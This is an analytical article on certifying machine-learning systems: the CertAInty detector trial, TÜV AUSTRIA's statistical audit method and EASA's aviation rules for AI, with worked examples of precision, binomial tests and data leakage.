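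They worked through two objectives. The first was to define metrics for performance on regular inputs. The second was to formalise the boundary of the system's application, quantify how well the tests cover it "if possible", and set target ranges for that coverage.

For a detector, precision and recall are calculated as follows:

Precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

Recall = correct detections ÷ all vehicles present

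Suppose the pictures show 100 vehicles and the detector draws 90 boxes, 81 of them correct. Its precision is 90 per cent and its recall is 81 per cent. The 9 wrong boxes are false alarms, and the detector has missed 19 vehicles.

A box is correct if it has the right label and lies close enough to the box a person drew around the same vehicle. The usual measure of closeness is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes are 100-pixel squares and one lies 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so their intersection over union is 0.67. The detection would count as correct at a threshold of 0.5 and as wrong at 0.7.

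Average precision combines all of this. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the user decides how confident it must be before a box counts. Lowering that cut-off finds more vehicles but usually adds false alarms, so recall rises while precision falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. The version called mAP@50 requires an overlap of at least 0.5. The stricter mAP@50-95 repeats the calculation at ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95, and averages the results. (The "m" stands for the mean over all classes, although Billeter and colleagues also use the labels for single classes.)

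### What the test scores show

The researchers set a goal of more than 90 per cent precision, averaged over the seven classes. They say openly that they chose this figure arbitrarily, because they wanted to demonstrate an assessment and not to build a finely tuned detector. They trained the network for almost 100 passes through the data, until mean precision on the validation pictures settled above 90 per cent. Then they ran the final test:

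| Vehicle | Labelled in all data | Precision | Recall | mAP@50 as printed | mAP@50-95 as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dump truck | 3,470 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loader | 2,799 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Excavator | 3,793 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Roller | 2,843 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Mobile crane | 456 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Bulldozer | 918 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
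| Grader | 787 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Mean of the seven | | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Mean precision on the test pictures is about 87 per cent, so the detector missed its goal. Billeter and colleagues move on to the second objective without saying whether the first was met. The gap between validation and test is not surprising, because developers who stop training when a score passes a threshold will sometimes stop on a lucky score that does not carry over to new pictures. This is why developers keep a separate test set, and why a pass on validation data should not count towards a certificate. The scheme calls for an expected performance on each set of data, but the example has a single goal, and the validation data were used to reach it.

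Precision was also a doubtful choice for the goal. The detector missed 38 per cent of the dump trucks and 41 per cent of the mobile cranes, although the crane figure is very rough because the test set contains only about 23 cranes. Scarce data cannot explain the missed dump trucks, since only excavators are more common in the collections. If the system were meant to warn workers about approaching vehicles, these misses would probably matter more than false alarms, and precision does not count them. If it were meant to bill a contractor for machines on site, precision might be the right measure. Billeter and colleagues do not say how the detections would be used, so we cannot tell which scores would be good enough.

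The two columns for average precision appear to contain a mistake. For six of the seven vehicles, the printed mAP@50-95 is higher than mAP@50, which it should never exceed. mAP@50-95 averages the results at overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and average precision cannot rise with the threshold because any box that meets a strict threshold also meets a looser one.

Precision and recall provide a second check. At a given overlap threshold, average precision must be at least precision multiplied by recall at any confidence cut-off. For bulldozers that product is 0.89 × 0.97, or 0.86. If the researchers calculated precision and recall at the usual overlap of 0.5, the printed mAP@50 of 0.76 is impossible, but the 0.96 in the next column would fit. The two column labels were most likely swapped. However, the figures for rollers are plausible only as printed, so there may be another error.

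Neither of these two metrics had a goal, so no verdict depended on them. But if the applicant had promised a mean mAP@50 of 0.80, the detector would have failed with the figures as printed and passed comfortably with their labels swapped. An assessor could find such a mistake without running the model, by checking whether the reported numbers are compatible with each other.

### Simulated weather and camera faults

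For the second objective, the researchers altered the pictures to imitate conditions within the ODD:

| Part of the ODD | Simulated disturbances |
|---|---|
| Camera | Uniform noise, Gaussian noise, rotation, blur, motion blur |
| Lighting | Brightening, contrast changes, blooming (strong light that spills over nearby areas) |
| Weather and air | Fog, snow, rain, sand and dust, each at five strengths |

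Five of the eight camera and lighting disturbances come from ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, the robustness report that European standards bodies have adopted. The weather effects come from research papers. Some are based on the physics of light and others partly on machine learning. The researchers also combined disturbances, such as rain with motion blur, since a real camera may face several at once.

Simulation lets the tester show the detector the same vehicles in the same positions with and without fog, so any change in the score must come from the fog. Real photographs rarely allow this comparison. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) took the idea further for drone detectors by re-rendering whole city scenes in a game engine, with the camera and the drone's path unchanged. They did this partly because rain that software draws onto a finished photograph has no physical connection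 to the scene's depth and lighting, and often leaves visible artefacts.

However, the detector's results in simulated weather are hard to use. Billeter and colleagues report a "significant impact" on performance, especially from combined disturbances, but give no figures. The second objective requires target ranges, which they left to be set later, based on the results. Setting targets after seeing the results is risky in a real certification, because an applicant who knew that the detector found 55 per cent of vehicles in heavy snow would be tempted to set the target at 50 per cent. They also left out deliberate attacks and drift (gradual change in a system's surroundings or behaviour after deployment), and acknowledged that a complete evaluation would include them.

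The list of disturbances includes brightening but not darkening. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that night consistently caused the largest losses in tests of several detectors for driving. The average precision of YOLOv8n, a later relative of the construction-site detector, fell by 29 per cent in rain but did not measurably fall in fog. A detector for a construction site that works under floodlights in winter would need a test in poor light.

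The precision goal would be even less suitable here than on clear pictures. Suppose fog hides half the vehicles the detector used to find. It now draws 45 boxes instead of 90, and 40 of the 45 are correct. Precision barely changes, from 90 to 89 per cent, but recall falls from 81 to 40 per cent. A detector could meet a precision target in almost any weather by reporting only the few vehicles that are still clearly visible.

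Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether a network's performance under simulated disturbances predicts its performance under real ones. They studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and compared each network's score on artificially altered pictures with its score on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly.

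| Simulated disturbance | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulation is a reliable substitute overall, with exceptions for particular conditions. These exceptions are awkward for a certifier because an ODD lists particular conditions. Oddly, simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. Even a high correlation supports only a comparison between networks, which can help a buyer choose the more robust of two detectors. A pass mark depends on absolute performance, and the correlation does not show that a detector with a recall of 80 per cent in simulated snow will also reach 80 per cent in real snow.

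The alterations in that study were simpler than the physics-based weather in CertAInty, which may well predict real performance better. Checking this would require photographs of real sites in bad weather. An easier step is to compare how simulated and real images look. In *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for software that counts people in crowds, simulated rain and snow had to fall within the range of real photographs on selected measures of appearance. *CrowdCC* notes that this does not establish whether robustness rankings carry over to natural weather.

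### What a target range could look like

A study from November 2026 shows how an applicant might complete the step that Billeter and colleagues postponed. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, tested three vehicle detectors on 7,481 driving pictures with simulated fog, rain, snow and low light. They required an F1 score of at least 0.65 in every condition. F1 is a single number that falls when either false alarms or misses increase:

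F1 = 2 × correct detections ÷ (2 × correct detections + false alarms + misses)

A fixed threshold turns every combination of weather and light into a pass or a fail, so the tester can draw the boundary between them. On clear pictures, the detector YOLO11s was the best of the three, with an F1 of 0.78. In medium fog combined with the strongest low-light setting, it scored 0.643 and was the only one to fail, while RT-DETR-L, which had the worst clear-weather score, passed with 0.667. Over all 4,201 conditions, however, YOLO11s met the requirement in 3,007 and RT-DETR-L in 489. A buyer who compared the detectors only in that combination of fog and low light would choose the wrong one for most other conditions, but clear-weather scores alone would not reveal YOLO11s's failure.

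The boundary is also specific to one detector. When Li and colleagues used the results of one detector to predict where another would pass, the share of wrong predictions rose from about 1 per cent to 34.5 per cent. A certifier therefore cannot assume that weather tests of one model apply to another, which is a good reason to have a pipeline that repeats the tests for each model.

Such testing need not cover every combination of conditions. Three disturbances at nine strengths each make 729 combinations, but Li and colleagues located the boundary accurately enough with about 69 on average, by always testing the most informative combination next. Their threshold of 0.65 still has no connection to safety. They chose it because it was the highest round figure that all three detectors could reach in clear weather. A certifier would need a threshold based on how the detector will be used, such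 as how many vehicles a warning system can miss before workers are worse off for trusting it. The conditions were also simulated, so the same doubts about fog and darkness apply.

### Claims, concessions and later use

The published trials, on skin lesions and construction vehicles, show that someone can follow the path from an objective to a test and obtain a number. This is weaker than what Forster and colleagues claim, which is that the scheme is a "complete operational framework" linking regulation to measurable objectives and that the trials demonstrate its effectiveness in real-world scenarios. Neither trial ends with a decision to certify or refuse, and both use public image collections. Denzel and colleagues say the team also validated its methods on applications from industrial partners, who could ask to remain anonymous. Those trials may have been more demanding, but outsiders cannot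 judge them.

Forster and colleagues concede that the scheme is weaker where good metrics do not exist. They say that fairness has no universally accepted metric and that human oversight is difficult to test automatically. They expect particular trouble with large language models, because the models' behaviour depends on context and is sometimes unpredictable, and judging their outputs is partly a matter of opinion. A tester can measure how much a detector's box around an excavator overlaps with the correct box, but a contract has no single correct summary to compare with a model's. The researchers conclude that such models need new requirements, means of compliance and methods.

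ZHAW's *Developing a framework for certifying AI systems* reports that CertX already bases its assessments of AI products on the CertAInty framework. SGS (2024), a large Swiss testing and certification group, announced on 16 December 2024 that it had bought CertX, then a firm of ten people. On its *Data & Artificial Intelligence* page, SGS offers assessments "powered by CertX" and lists several standards that they follow, including the ISO/IEC 24029 series on robustness. The list does not include CertAInty, and neither ZHAW nor SGS names a product that has received a certificate under the scheme.

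SGS (2026) said in March that it would extend CertX's AI expertise across its worldwide network. In July, SGS (2026) described a system, developed with CertX, in which AI converts standards into machine-readable requirements and matches an applicant's evidence to them, while human experts make the final decision. This resembles the Jira checklist but automates part of the clerical work. SGS reports large time savings in controlled trials, but doesn't report how often the system overlooks missing evidence.

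CertX is also working on the gap that the researchers identified for language models. It is the main assessment provider in RobustifAI, a three-year, 7.3-million-euro EU project to make generative AI reliable, according to SGS's *CertX Selected for the EU’s EUR 7.3 Million RobustifAI Project* (2025). The 18 partners plan to test their methods in cars, service robots and cybersecurity.

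## TÜV AUSTRIA's audits: testing whether a performance target is met

The precision goal for the construction-vehicle detector was arbitrary, and its test scores were reported without margins of error. The Austrian certification company TÜV AUSTRIA has built a scheme around the two elements missing there, a justified target and a statistical test of whether the system meets it. The company started work in 2019 with the machine-learning institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz, and they published their first audit catalogue with the white paper *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021). *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the second edition and the mistakes that auditors have found.

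The catalogue covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. According to TÜV AUSTRIA's web page *Trusted AI*, certification is so far open only to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Auditors read the documentation, interview the developers and inspect the model. The process takes three to four months from order to certificate. The scheme is not accredited. TÜV AUSTRIA certifies only that a system meets the catalogue's own requirements, and its certificate cannot replace the assessment by a notified body that the AI Act requires for some systems.

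### Functional trustworthiness

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) set out the scheme's central rule in a position paper, *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*. They objected that the draft AI Act required a huge amount of documentation but no testable level of quality. They wanted to test AI systems on random samples, much as drug trials test medicines, because nobody can work out analytically what a large network has learned. For example, a network may handle three or four inputs correctly and fail on another that lies between them.

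By their definition, a system is functionally trustworthy when it passes a statistical test of minimum performance requirements on independent samples from a precisely defined domain. The requirements must come from an analysis of the harm the system's errors could cause.

Schweighofer and colleagues ask the applicant to define the domain by describing how inputs arise in use, what technical conditions they must meet (such as camera resolution), and how to draw samples from the whole domain. An outsider should be able to follow this description and repeat the test. The ODD for the construction site listed fog and rain as conditions, but a sampling procedure also determines how often foggy images appear in the test, which affects the score.

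Their illustration is a system that inspects painted metal parts for scratches. Four in five parts are blue and the rest are red. A tester could pick parts at random from production, or pick equal numbers of each colour. The table shows what three imaginary systems would score:

| Blue parts judged correctly | Red parts judged correctly | Accuracy, random sample | Accuracy, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
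| 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| 100% | 60% | 92% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The system in the top row misjudges every red part, yet its accuracy under random sampling is 80 per cent. Random sampling is better for predicting how many wrong decisions the factory will see, as long as the mix of colours stays the same. Testing equal numbers of each colour makes a weakness on red parts more visible, but may give those parts too much weight if they are very rare.

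Reporting each colour separately, with a minimum for each, would probably be simplest. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for reporting metrics separately, because a combined figure hides the priorities behind it. But each additional minimum needs its own test and enough samples to support it.

### Where the minimum comes from

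Nessler and colleagues explain that risk managers in conventional engineering usually take the likelihood of a fault as given. With a trained model, they can set an acceptable likelihood and require the developers to meet it. Suppose the factory paints 10,000 parts a month, 500 of them are scratched, and it can accept 25 scratched parts reaching customers. The system may then miss at most 5 per cent of the scratched parts, so its recall must be at least 95 per cent.

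The calculation is easy once someone has chosen 25, but the choice is not technical. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Its developers could count each missed melanoma as some number of needless referrals, but any such number presumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of the health service. The researchers doubt that the draft harmonised standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, will settle such questions, and expect it to concentrate on procedure.

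TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme also leaves much of this to the applicant. Schweighofer and colleagues write that the strictness of the statistical test should depend on the residual risk the system's developers are willing to bear. This is reasonable for painted parts, since the manufacturer pays for the complaints. But patients bear most of the risk from a melanoma detector, so an auditor ought to ask whether they would accept the threshold.

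### The test, step by step

Suppose the requirement is an accuracy of 0.90. The tester starts from the *null hypothesis* that the system's true accuracy over the whole domain is 0.90 or lower, and the alternative hypothesis is that it is higher. The system passes only if there is strong evidence against the null hypothesis, so the burden of proof is on the applicant.

Before seeing any results, the tester sets the *significance level*, typically 0.05. This is the highest chance of a *type I error* that the tester will accept. Here, a type I error means passing a system that does not meet the requirement, and a *type II error* means failing a system that does. For a given number of samples, making one error less likely makes the other more likely.

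The tester then draws n samples, counts the correct answers (x) and calculates the p-value. This is the chance that a system with a true accuracy of exactly 0.90 would do at least this well by luck:

p = sum, for k from x to n, of C(n, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. If p is no higher than the significance level, the system passes. This is the binomial test, which suits any metric that is a simple proportion, including recall. Schweighofer and colleagues give two results for the same observed accuracy:

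| Samples | Correct | Observed accuracy | Lower 95% limit | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.885 | 0.117 | Fail |
| 200 | 188 | 0.94 | 0.904 | 0.032 | Pass |

A larger sample reduces the influence of chance, but the second system still only just passes. With one fewer correct answer (187), p would be about 0.057 and the system would fail.

A small sample also makes a good system more likely to fail. With 100 samples, a system needs 96 correct answers to pass, and one with a true accuracy of 0.94 has only about a 28 per cent chance of reaching that. With 200 samples its chance of passing is about 58 per cent, and with 400 about 87 per cent. The auditors list test sets that are too small among their typical findings, and an applicant who uses too few samples may well pay for a test that a good system fails. Requirements close to perfection need far larger samples,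 which is a serious obstacle in automated driving.

The test provides little evidence about resistance to deliberate attacks, whatever the sample size, because attackers search for inputs that random sampling would almost never produce. The catalogue therefore requires a separate assessment of such attacks.

### Several requirements at once

Most systems have to meet several requirements, and each test can give a wrong result. Suppose a system falls just short of ten requirements, and each of ten independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing it. The chance of at least one false pass, called the family-wise error rate, is then 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

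The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, each p-value must be no higher than 0.005, which keeps the chance of any false pass below 5 per cent. The correction also makes good systems fail more often. The system that passed with a p-value of 0.032 would fail if accuracy were one of two requirements, because the level for each would be 0.025.

Whether the correction is necessary depends on what the certificate claims. If it confirms each requirement separately, the correction protects a buyer who may rely on any one of them. But if a system must pass all ten tests to get a certificate, it can get one wrongly only by passing the test for every requirement that it misses. The chance of that is at most 5 per cent even without a correction. Schweighofer and colleagues want a family-wise level for all the requirements together, which is stricter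 than an all-or-nothing certificate needs. The correction matters more when an applicant tries several models and submits whichever one passes, since one lucky result is then enough to get a certificate.

### Twenty-three mobile cranes

The same arithmetic shows that the CertAInty test established little about mobile cranes. The detector found 59 per cent of the about 23 cranes in the final test. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for that recall runs from roughly 0.39 to 0.76, so the detector might miss anything from a quarter of the cranes to three in five. Finding 13 of 22 cranes would give the published recall. With those numbers, even the claim that the detector finds more than half of all cranes would fail the binomial test (p = 0.26).

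This interval is calculated as if every crane were an independent sample. But Billeter and colleagues note that a picture may contain several vehicles, and cranes in one picture share light, distance and dust. In the extreme case where every picture showed two cranes and the detector always found both or neither, the test would contain only 11 or 12 independent results, and the interval would widen to about 0.32 to 0.81.

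Narrowing the margin to 5 percentage points either way would take about 370 independent cranes, most of the 456 in the collection. Even then, the result would apply only to pictures like those in the collection, which is not a random sample of construction sites.

### Leakage between training and test data

The binomial test is meaningful only if the system has not been exposed to the test data before. Nessler and colleagues consider the result invalid if any information about the test samples has reached the training process, even indirectly through what the engineers know. They reject fixed test sets for certification because developers would eventually learn what was in them, so someone has to draw fresh samples after training. The argument also counts against basing certificates on public benchmarks, although the AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks.

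According to Schweighofer and colleagues, leakage often happens by accident. Auditors have found images from one video sequence in both the training and the test data. They have also found that developers had rescaled the data or selected features before splitting the dataset, which let statistics from the test part influence the model. Collecting different parts of the data from different websites can have a similar effect. If recordings of each bird species come from a different site with its own audio format, a model can learn to recognise the format instead of the bird. The white paper gives no figures for how common each mistake was or how many audits the list draws on.

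Its best-known example is *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), a network for detecting pneumonia, which used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The first version split the X-rays at random, 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for validation. Patients in this collection have 3.6 X-rays each on average, according to *Learning to recognize Abnormalities in Chest X-Rays with Location-Aware Dense Networks* (2018). A patient with four X-rays has a 59 per cent chance of having some in both sets under such a split. The network could then recognise the patient and reproduce the diagnosis from training, which would not help with new patients.

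Schweighofer and colleagues say that the network memorised patients, and that later revisions, which put no patient in both the training and test sets, performed worse. They give no figures, and a change in score after a new split is hard to attribute to leakage alone. *Learning to recognize Abnormalities* reports an AUROC for pneumonia of 0.731 on the official test set and 0.765 on another random split, although neither split had patients in both training and test sets. An auditor does not need to know how much the leakage raised the score, because the samples were not independent and that alone makes the test invalid.

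The mistake still occurs. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) reports that the same patient numbers appeared in the training and test parts of another public X-ray collection, so the researchers had to divide the images again by patient. The construction-vehicle detector raises a similar doubt, because keeping the same mix of vehicle types in each part of the data does not prevent pictures of the same crane from appearing in both training and test data.

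### Loose domains and simulated conditions

A statistically sound test can also cover the wrong domain. The auditors give the example of a system intended for all of Europe but trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Other domain definitions left out technical details of how the data were recorded, so a buyer could not tell whether a different camera would affect the system's performance.

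The auditors also object to applicants who imitate operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting pictures in those conditions. The model is then neither trained nor tested on pictures from the real conditions. The same objection applies to CertAInty's simulated weather, although it is more sophisticated than a simple filter. Under TÜV AUSTRIA's rule, a picture with artificial fog is not a sample from the domain, so a good score on such pictures cannot show that the detector meets its target in real fog.

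This objection is convincing when a test decides whether a system passes, but weaker when the test is used to find faults. If a detector stops seeing excavators in artificial fog, its developers have good reason to test it in real fog. Nessler and colleagues allow some synthetic samples if a precise mathematical argument supports their use in the application under test. Such an argument would be hard to make for fog, since Agnihotri and colleagues found that performance in simulated fog poorly predicted performance in real fog.

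Nessler and colleagues also permit testers to sample rare critical situations more often than they occur and adjust the calculation to compensate. If 2 per cent of a site's pictures are foggy, 1,000 random pictures will include only about 20 of them. A tester could instead collect 200 foggy and 800 clear pictures and weight the foggy results at 2 per cent of the overall score. This would also give a usable estimate for fog alone, but the tester would have to wait for enough foggy days.

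### Who decides what is representative

Schweighofer and colleagues accept that people will interpret even a careful written sampling recipe slightly differently. They therefore borrow the "average informed user" from law, where courts use a hypothetical average consumer to judge product labels and instructions. The true domain is what reasonably informed users, taken together, understand the recipe to mean. A test set is representative if it is drawn independently and at random from that domain.

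This is more honest than claiming that the definition is exact, but it is hard to apply. In practice, the auditor has to imagine how an average informed user would judge each case. That is probably easy for painted parts, but informed users might disagree about whether a smartphone picture of a mole belongs in the domain if it is blurred or if hair covers half the mole. An auditor could ask several dermatologists to use the definition to accept or reject the same hundred borderline pictures, and see how often they agree.

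Even with an agreed definition, the sample may include too few people of some kinds. This matters because melanoma can look different in different populations. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that developers commonly use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups the same in each part of the data. Covering every combination of several properties requires a lot of data. Two sexes, four skin types, five age bands and two diagnoses make 80 groups, so 200 pictures for each would total 16,000. Developers who balance each property separately need far fewer, but their test set may contain hardly any older women with dark skin, so poor performance for them could go unnoticed.

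### When the model or its inputs change

TÜV AUSTRIA carries out a monitoring audit every year and requires re-certification after three years. The statistical evidence can become invalid sooner, because it applies only to the exact weights that the auditors tested. Retraining on new data can make a network worse at things it used to do well. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, a system will generally lose its certificate after an unwarranted modification, but a careful refinement should be possible if the new version goes through the same assessments.

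Repeating the test brings back the problem of multiple testing. A developer who retrains an inadequate model ten times and tests each version at 0.05 could have a 40 per cent chance of a false pass. Schweighofer and colleagues propose two remedies for testing successive versions. In *fixed sequence testing*, each version is tested at the full level of 0.05, but after the first failure no later version can pass, which is harsh on a developer who makes one bad update.

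The more lenient *fallback procedure* divides the significance level among the planned versions in advance, for example as 0.025, 0.015 and 0.010. If the first version passes, its share carries over and the second is tested at 0.040. If the first version fails, its share is lost and the second is tested at 0.015. The chance of any false pass stays at or below 5 per cent. Each round also needs fresh samples, or the developers could tune the next version to the old ones. Neither procedure would help with a system that keeps changing itself in use. Nessler and colleagues argue that no test can establish such a system's future behaviour in advance.

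The inputs can change even if the model does not. Checking accuracy continuously requires correct labels, which are often expensive, so Schweighofer and colleagues suggest watching the inputs for a shift in their distribution. They rely on a mathematical limit:

|error before the shift − error after it| ≤ d

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any set of inputs. If the share of red parts rises from 20 to 50 per cent and nothing else changes, d is 0.3, so accuracy can fall by at most 30 points. The accuracy of the system that gets every red part wrong would fall by the full 30 points, from 80 to 50 per cent, while one equally accurate on both colours would lose nothing. An alarm should therefore lead to a check of the model's accuracy on newly labelled parts before anyone retrains it.

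The limit holds only while the right answer for each input stays the same. If a customer starts rejecting faint scratches that it used to accept, the pictures will look the same and the monitor will raise no alarm, although the system now gives more wrong answers. The auditors list failure to detect this kind of change, called concept drift, among their typical findings. Detecting it takes newly labelled samples, and a yearly audit would be a good time to collect them.

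## European aviation: objectives first, means of compliance later

TÜV AUSTRIA could choose its own tests because no law requires anyone to hold its certificate. In aviation, by contrast, a neural network that forms part of an aircraft's design cannot fly until an authority approves it. In the EU, that authority is usually the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). When manufacturers first proposed such networks, there was no agreed way to show that one was reliable. EASA published the objectives and left most of the means of compliance for later.

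### A binding condition with no method attached

An aviation authority writes a "special condition" when a product has a feature that the ordinary rules were not written to cover. One example is EASA's three-page *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, usually known as SC-AI-01, dated 19 April 2022. Applicants had proposed deep neural networks for small aeroplanes, and EASA found that the existing specifications lacked adequate provisions for explaining an AI system's outputs or assessing its ethics.

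The one-sentence condition requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in Chapter C of EASA's first "concept paper" on machine learning, a guidance document, and to plan the system's development accordingly. On the form, EASA ticked "No" for associated means of compliance.

Applicants therefore could not skip an objective, but they had no method that EASA had promised to accept. The condition lists the concept paper only as advisory material, alongside the standards for conventional airborne software and hardware. EASA held no separate consultation on the condition because the concept paper had already gone through one in 2021, although people were then commenting on guidance rather than a binding condition.

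### From guidance to rule

EASA published its second concept paper, the 283-page Issue 02, in March 2024. It covers two levels of AI. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. EASA lists "anticipated" means of compliance for many objectives, but warns that the paper is not yet definitive guidance and that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA also acknowledges that current technology may not meet some of the objectives.

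EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out a four-step rulemaking task to turn this guidance into law. EASA first writes a general framework, then general means of compliance, then changes to the rules for the aviation domains that the AI Act names, and finally changes for other areas such as aerodromes. The framework responds to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15, so Article 15's loosely worded duties of accuracy and robustness will apply to aviation through EASA's more detailed objectives.

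| Document | Date | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SC-AI-01 | April 2022 | Final, with no means of compliance attached |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance, and the basis for the rulemaking |
| NPA 2025-07, the general rules | November 2025 | Comments closed in March; EASA's responses awaited |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Comments closed in August |
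| Second proposal, the domain rules | Promised for 2026 | Still to come |

The full title of notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, given in the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), refers to detailed specifications with "associated acceptable means of compliance and guidance material". An acceptable means of compliance is a method that EASA publishes and agrees to accept, though applicants may propose another. The means of compliance missing from SC-AI-01 therefore now exist in draft, at least in general form. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that it had not yet appeared as of 10 September. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that the phase containing the rulemaking runs until 2027, so EASA's plan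 leaves some time for delay.

The proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3, where a person may supervise remotely or not at all, and to additional techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper under its current roadmap.

Approvals have also come more slowly than the guidance. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first applications within twelve months, starting with systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection. But EASA's (2026) account of its AI work, prepared for a September conference, lists guidance, research and proposed rules, and names no approved product.

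### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

For conventional software, aviation relies on development assurance. Engineers refine requirements step by step until they can write code, then check the results against each level of requirements in reverse order. This process, drawn as a V, works poorly for a neural network because, as Cofer pointed out, nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights.

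EASA's approach is learning assurance, which it defines as all the planned and systematic actions that substantiate, "at an adequate level of confidence", that the developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, and sufficiently generalise and withstand disturbance. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as "adequate" and "sufficiently", which the definition leaves to the individual objectives.

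The process that goes with it looks like a W, because developers go down and up twice. Suppose an airport wants a camera that spots debris on the runway, such as a bolt or a piece of tyre. The steps would run roughly as follows:

1. Engineers derive requirements for the camera's network from those for the whole system, and describe the conditions it must handle.
2. They collect, label and check the pictures.
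3. They choose a type of network and a training method, and train it.
4. They verify the trained network. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. They convert the network to run on the equipment at the runway.
6. They verify the converted version and integrate it.
7. They check independently that the data and the learning process were sound, and then test the component against its requirements.

The second descent is needed because developers usually train the network on powerful computers and then shrink it to fit smaller ones, for example by rounding its weights. Rounding can change some answers, so a good test result at step 4 may not hold at step 6. Conventional parts of the system go through an ordinary V at the same time.

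EASA distinguishes the operational domain, the conditions for the whole system, from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for the machine-learning part. The ODD can add conditions that matter only to a sensor, such as blur from vibration. It can also be narrower than the operational domain. If the debris camera fails in heavy snow, its developers may exclude heavy snow from the ODD and leave the rest of the system to handle it, perhaps by sending out a patrol car.

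As in the CertAInty scheme, a narrower ODD makes the tests easier, and the concept paper suggests that developers could stop refining the ODD once the model reaches its required performance. As a safeguard, another objective requires developers to capture requirements for monitoring the ODD and detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A certifier would need to know how often the camera will switch itself off, because even a camera that is 99 per cent accurate may be of little use in Oslo if it switches itself off every winter.

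### Three objectives and their means of compliance

The gap between an objective and a usable test varies considerably by topic. Under objective DA-04, the applicant specifies quality requirements for all data used in training and testing. These must cover the data's origin, labelling, accuracy, resolution and protection from corruption, as well as the independence of the training, validation and test sets. They must also cover completeness, meaning that the data cover the whole ODD, and representativeness, meaning that the data have roughly the mix of conditions the system will meet in use.

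The anticipated means of compliance starts from ED-76A, a standard for processing aeronautical data, and lists properties that the requirements should describe. Most of these repeat the objective, but the list adds timeliness, meaning confidence that the data will suit the period of use, and any manipulation of the data, such as anonymisation. It omits the independence of the data sets. It only names completeness and representativeness again, so an applicant cannot use it to determine how many pictures of wet bolts at dusk are enough. EASA expects to refine the text as industry standards advance, in particular the joint standard ED-324/ARP6983.

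Several objectives cover robustness. As worded in the MLEAP consortium's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024), LM-02 requires the applicant to set the metrics for robustness and stability and their acceptable levels. LM-12 requires verification that the trained model is stable, and LM-13 that it is robust in adverse conditions. For the debris camera, the applicant might set a limit under LM-02 that recall may fall by no more than 3 percentage points when the lens is wet, and test this under LM-13.

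The candidate methods are empirical, statistical and formal, the same three families as in the ISO/IEC report on robustness that European standards bodies have adopted. The applicant proposes both the disturbance and the tolerated loss, much as under Article 15. However, an aviation applicant has to persuade EASA to accept its choices, whereas most makers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own.

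EASA asks for more on generalisation than on any other topic. LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation guarantees", which the applicant can use in the safety case, and LM-14 requires a check of the anticipated bounds on the test data. The first draft of the guidance, as quoted by Aviation Today (2021), already described the main challenge as "providing guarantees" that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on unseen operational data. The corresponding sentence in Issue 02 refers only to an adequate level of confidence, but LM-04 still requires the guarantees to be quantifiable.

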